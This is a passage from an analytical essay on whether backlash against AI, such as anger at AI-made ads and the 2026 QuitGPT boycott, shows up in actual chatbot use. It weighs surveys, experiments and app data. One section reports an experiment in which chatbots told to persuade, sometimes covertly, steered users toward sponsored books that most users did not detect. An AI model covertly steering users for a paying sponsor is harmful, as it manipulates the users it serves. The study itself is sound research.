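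*The AI Paradox* describes a similar plateau. About half of Gen Z used AI at least weekly in both 2025 and 2026, while the share excited about it fell from 36% to 22% and the share angry about it rose from 22% to 31%. Anger among daily users barely changed, so most of the increase must have come from people who used AI less often. A Gallup researcher quoted in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) suggested that poor prospects for entry-level workers caused the anger, which was highest among the oldest of Gen Z.

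The clearest sign of a fall in AI use comes from Annenberg, which surveyed mostly the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are slightly larger than sampling error would explain.

Dislike of AI is a doubtful explanation for that drop in use, because the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to just under 40%. School holidays could account for part of it, as they could for the summer drop in Apptopia's count of American chatbot users. But opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so people did turn against one part of the industry. Annenberg could learn more by checking whether the people who were most negative in spring were the ones who had stopped using AI by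 summer, but its published tables don't include that comparison.

### Control, effort and jobs

People choose when to open a chatbot and can ignore its answer, but they don't choose when a commercial interrupts a film. This difference in control could explain why someone likes chatbots and dislikes AI advertising. It can't explain why they would like an AI-generated commercial less than a human-made one, because they chose neither. It also doesn't fit Gallup's finding that people accept AI for early drafts far more readily than AI-made actors, since viewers control neither. Control probably matters mainly because many people dislike advertising of any kind.

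Low effort better explains the difference between AI-generated and human-made advertisements. Ana asks a chatbot to shorten an email because she wants to save effort, but if a company saves effort on its commercial, she may conclude that it also does so on its shampoo. The labelling experiments by Patil and Rice and by Carney and colleagues support this explanation, and some companies seem to believe it too. Marketing Brew reports that Apple and other brands have published behind-the-scenes footage to emphasise that people made their advertisements by hand.

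Some people object to AI advertising because they expect AI to take work from artists and actors. They could still use AI themselves without much inconsistency. Someone who makes a birthday card with AI would probably never have hired an illustrator, whereas a large company would have hired a crew for a Christmas ad. Pew found that 34% of adults under 30 use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, and most of that use probably doesn't take work from professionals.

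The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The explanation fits the strong objections to AI-made people and voices, which remain even when the company discloses their use. Young adults dislike AI-generated advertising most, but surveys conflict on whether they also worry most about jobs. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, more than in any older group, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found Gen Z the most pessimistic about jobs. Gallup's survey, however, found that people aged 45 to 59 were more likely than the young to expect job losses. Fear for jobs may therefore explain some of the dislike, but these surveys can't show how much.

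All of these explanations could apply to the same person, and none of them implies that someone who dislikes an AI-generated commercial should stop using a chatbot.

### Products people wish did not exist

People sometimes use a product mainly because others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call it a product market trap when people feel pressure to use something that they would prefer didn't exist. Their experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, whose results on TikTok came up earlier as a warning about measures of value, asked about three situations:

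1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if the researchers were also asking the other participants at your university to deactivate?
3. How much would you pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at your university, including you, to deactivate together?

The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly by later drawing a sum at random and offering it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could miss an offer she would have liked.

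| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need, if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users would pay, for everyone to leave together | $43 | $9 |

The TikTok figures are slightly lower than those in the 2023 version of the research. An ordinary measure of consumer surplus would use the $55, which implies that TikTok makes its users better off, but the $24 suggests that the average user would be better off if nobody nearby had it. Among users who preferred a world without the platform, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5% of students preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison.

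A user's friends don't post on a chatbot as they do on TikTok, so in that respect a chatbot is more like a maps app. Any pressure to use one would have to come mainly from competition, such as a student might feel when classmates write their essays with ChatGPT.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on parents of teenagers. In the main experiment, 993 American parents said how much money they would forgo to get their child a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60. They answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 then received either a subscription or cash, depending on their answers.

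Parents' offers rose by $1.83 for every ten-point increase in other teenagers' use, so an increase from 20% to 80% added about $11, or more than 60%. The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a study in which students who had learned with a chatbot later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. Those parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, and 57% of them preferred that no student be allowed to use it, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents did.

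Follow-up experiments found little evidence that parents offered more because they took other families' use as a sign that the product was good. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly improve their opinion of its quality or reduce their support for a ban.

The result is close to a trap, but the experiment didn't repeat all the steps of the TikTok study. Parents could say they wanted AI out of schools without paying anything towards a ban. The product was for schoolwork, where children compete for marks. Only about half of the people recruited passed the comprehension question and took part. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common type of answer was about falling behind, but only about 20% mentioned it. No published experiment seems to ask adults what they would pay for everyone around them, themselves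 included, to give up chatbots.

A chatbot could also leave people worse off by weakening the alternatives. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which users leave a question-and-answer forum for a chatbot. The forum gets worse as they leave, and the chatbot's answers go out of date between rounds of training. In some cases, everyone ends up worse off than if the chatbot had never existed, but the forum is no longer good enough to return to. The model doesn't show that this has actually happened.

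Trapped users can keep using a product for years, even though they resent it, because leaving alone would be worse for them than staying. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), teenagers said they would follow a ban only if two in three of their peers did. Demand of this kind could also fall quickly if a school or a government got most people to stop at once.

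### Friend and the Super Bowl

Some protests have been aimed at AI products themselves, as when vandals defaced posters for Friend, a pendant worn as an AI companion. The vandals felt strongly, but they were probably never going to buy the pendant. Testing whether they put off anyone else would require sales and active-user figures from before and after the advertising campaign, preferably in cities with and without the posters. Even a collapse in sales would be weak evidence about demand for chatbots, which are free and aren't worn.

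The Super Bowl in February 2026 included advertisements for AI companies as well as advertisements made with AI. Marketing Brew mentions a commercial by Svedka, a vodka brand, that used AI to animate its robots. Anthropic advertised its chatbot, Claude, with a commercial that mocked putting advertisements in chatbots. A viewer who hated Svedka's robots might have enjoyed Anthropic's joke and installed Claude. New installs after a commercial like Anthropic's mainly measure the effect of reaching a huge audience, so they can't show whether viewers approve of AI.

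### Advertisements inside ChatGPT

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT the same month. In a survey by his own company, Johnson found that 41% of US adults called AI ads intrusive, 26% found them helpful and 33% said it depended on how they were targeted. He concludes that more than two-thirds of the answers depend on how companies deliver the ads, but only the 33% said so, and some of the 41% might object to any ad in a chatbot.

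Only 8% of respondents said they would pay a monthly fee for AI without advertisements, while 40% chose a free version with them. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that many people would put up with advertisements they dislike if the alternative cost money.

App reviews are more hostile. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, found that 91% of reviews about advertising were negative, compared with 73% of those about prices and subscriptions. Most complaints about advertising concerned Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers suggest that people hold AI assistants to a different standard from other apps. To show that, they would need to compare these reviews with reviews about advertising in other apps, such as games or weather apps, because few people write reviews to praise advertising in any app.

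ChatGPT's reported weekly users rose from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in September, so advertising didn't cause a visible loss worldwide. A smaller loss could be hidden in that total, because growth was slow until July and new users in countries without advertisements could have replaced people who left because of them. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing retention between users who saw advertisements and similar users who didn't.

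### Advertising that users don't notice

Users can't object to advertising they don't recognise. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which appear beside an answer, from generative ones, which the AI model writes into the answer. For example, a user who asks for running shoes under $100 might get a friendly paragraph about a brand that has paid for the mention.

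Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well generative advertising works. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

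| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

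The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books, and most didn't realise that it was steering them. Warning people and labelling the books didn't significantly change their choices. The chatbot swayed fewer people when it concealed its attempts to persuade, but still far more than the search page did.

Participants could also swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it.

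OpenAI describes its advertisements as labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, so they are closer to Wu and Bao's static kind. The nearest match is the second row of the table, where the increase over the search page could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT's advertisements manipulate people, but it does show why steady user numbers would be poor evidence of acceptance if a company put paid recommendations inside the answers. If a scandal later exposed the practice, millions of users could learn at once about recommendations they hadn't recognized as paid.

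The book also cost the participants almost nothing, and they had used the chatbot for only a few minutes. Someone who has trusted ChatGPT with medical questions for two years might react much more strongly to the same discovery.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer protest against a chatbot in 2026 had little to do with advertising. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a campaign called QuitGPT began in January and grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to work with the US Defense Department. Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before.

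That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many people delete the app on a normal day. If 10,000 people normally did, the increase would have brought the number to 39,500, a tiny share of ChatGPT's American users. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that the app still had about 250 million daily users worldwide.

Downloads fell much less than uninstalls rose. Samaa TV, citing Sensor Tower, reported that American downloads of ChatGPT grew by 14% on the Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. Saturday's fall mostly reversed Friday's rise. Together, the three changes put Sunday's downloads about 6% below Thursday's.

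The campaign's totals aren't counts of cancellations. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that the 1.5 million people the campaign first claimed included those who had shared a message or registered on its website. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million signatures. Even if every signature came from a paying subscriber who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its 50 million consumer subscribers, only slightly more than the 4.3% monthly loss that Rolfes's estimate of normal churn implies.

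Many people seem to have moved to a rival. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads that Saturday and also passed it in Apple's App Store. Similarweb put Claude's downloads that week at about 20 times their January level, but warned that the defence dispute might not be the only cause. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials had run three weeks earlier. App data don't show whether the people who deleted ChatGPT installed Claude, so some may have given up chatbots altogether.

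ChatGPT had gained 100 million weekly users by the end of July. The boycott may have contributed to the slow growth in those months, but growth had already been slow during the winter.

The boycott shows that chatbot users can act on an objection within a day when a similar product is free and easy to install. Dislike of AI-generated advertising is less likely to make them leave ChatGPT, because leaving doesn't punish the company that ran the commercial. Someone who objects to a shampoo company's commercial can protest by buying another shampoo.

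### The indicators side by side

An indicator is better evidence of durable demand for AI products if it records what people do with those products, and if they would have lost something by acting differently. Most measures of the advertising backlash don't record what people do with AI products, and many user counts record use that people could have given up with little loss.

| Indicator | What it measures | Whose behaviour | Cost to the person | What it says about durable demand |
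|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | Reach | Anyone who used the product | A few minutes | Little without retention |
| Retention after a year | Continued use | A group of new users | Time, again and again | Good evidence of habit, though some users may feel trapped |
| Paying subscribers | Willingness to pay | A minority of users | Money every month | Strong at today's prices, weak if prices rise |
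| Payment needed to give up AI | Value to the user | People in an experiment | Losing AI for a time, if the offer is real | Good for AI in general, poor for any one company |
| Use after advertisements arrive | Tolerance of advertising | Mostly free users | Attention | Good if users notice the advertisements and researchers follow the same people |
| Uninstalls during a boycott | Rejection of one company | Users who object | The effort of switching | Loyalty to the company may be weak, but demand for AI may not be |
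| Opinions of AI-generated advertising | Attitudes | Users and non-users | None | Very little |
| Clicks on AI-generated advertising | Immediate interest | People who see an advertisement | A few seconds | Almost nothing about use of chatbots |
| Online protest | Strength of feeling | People who post | A few minutes | Very little unless use falls too |
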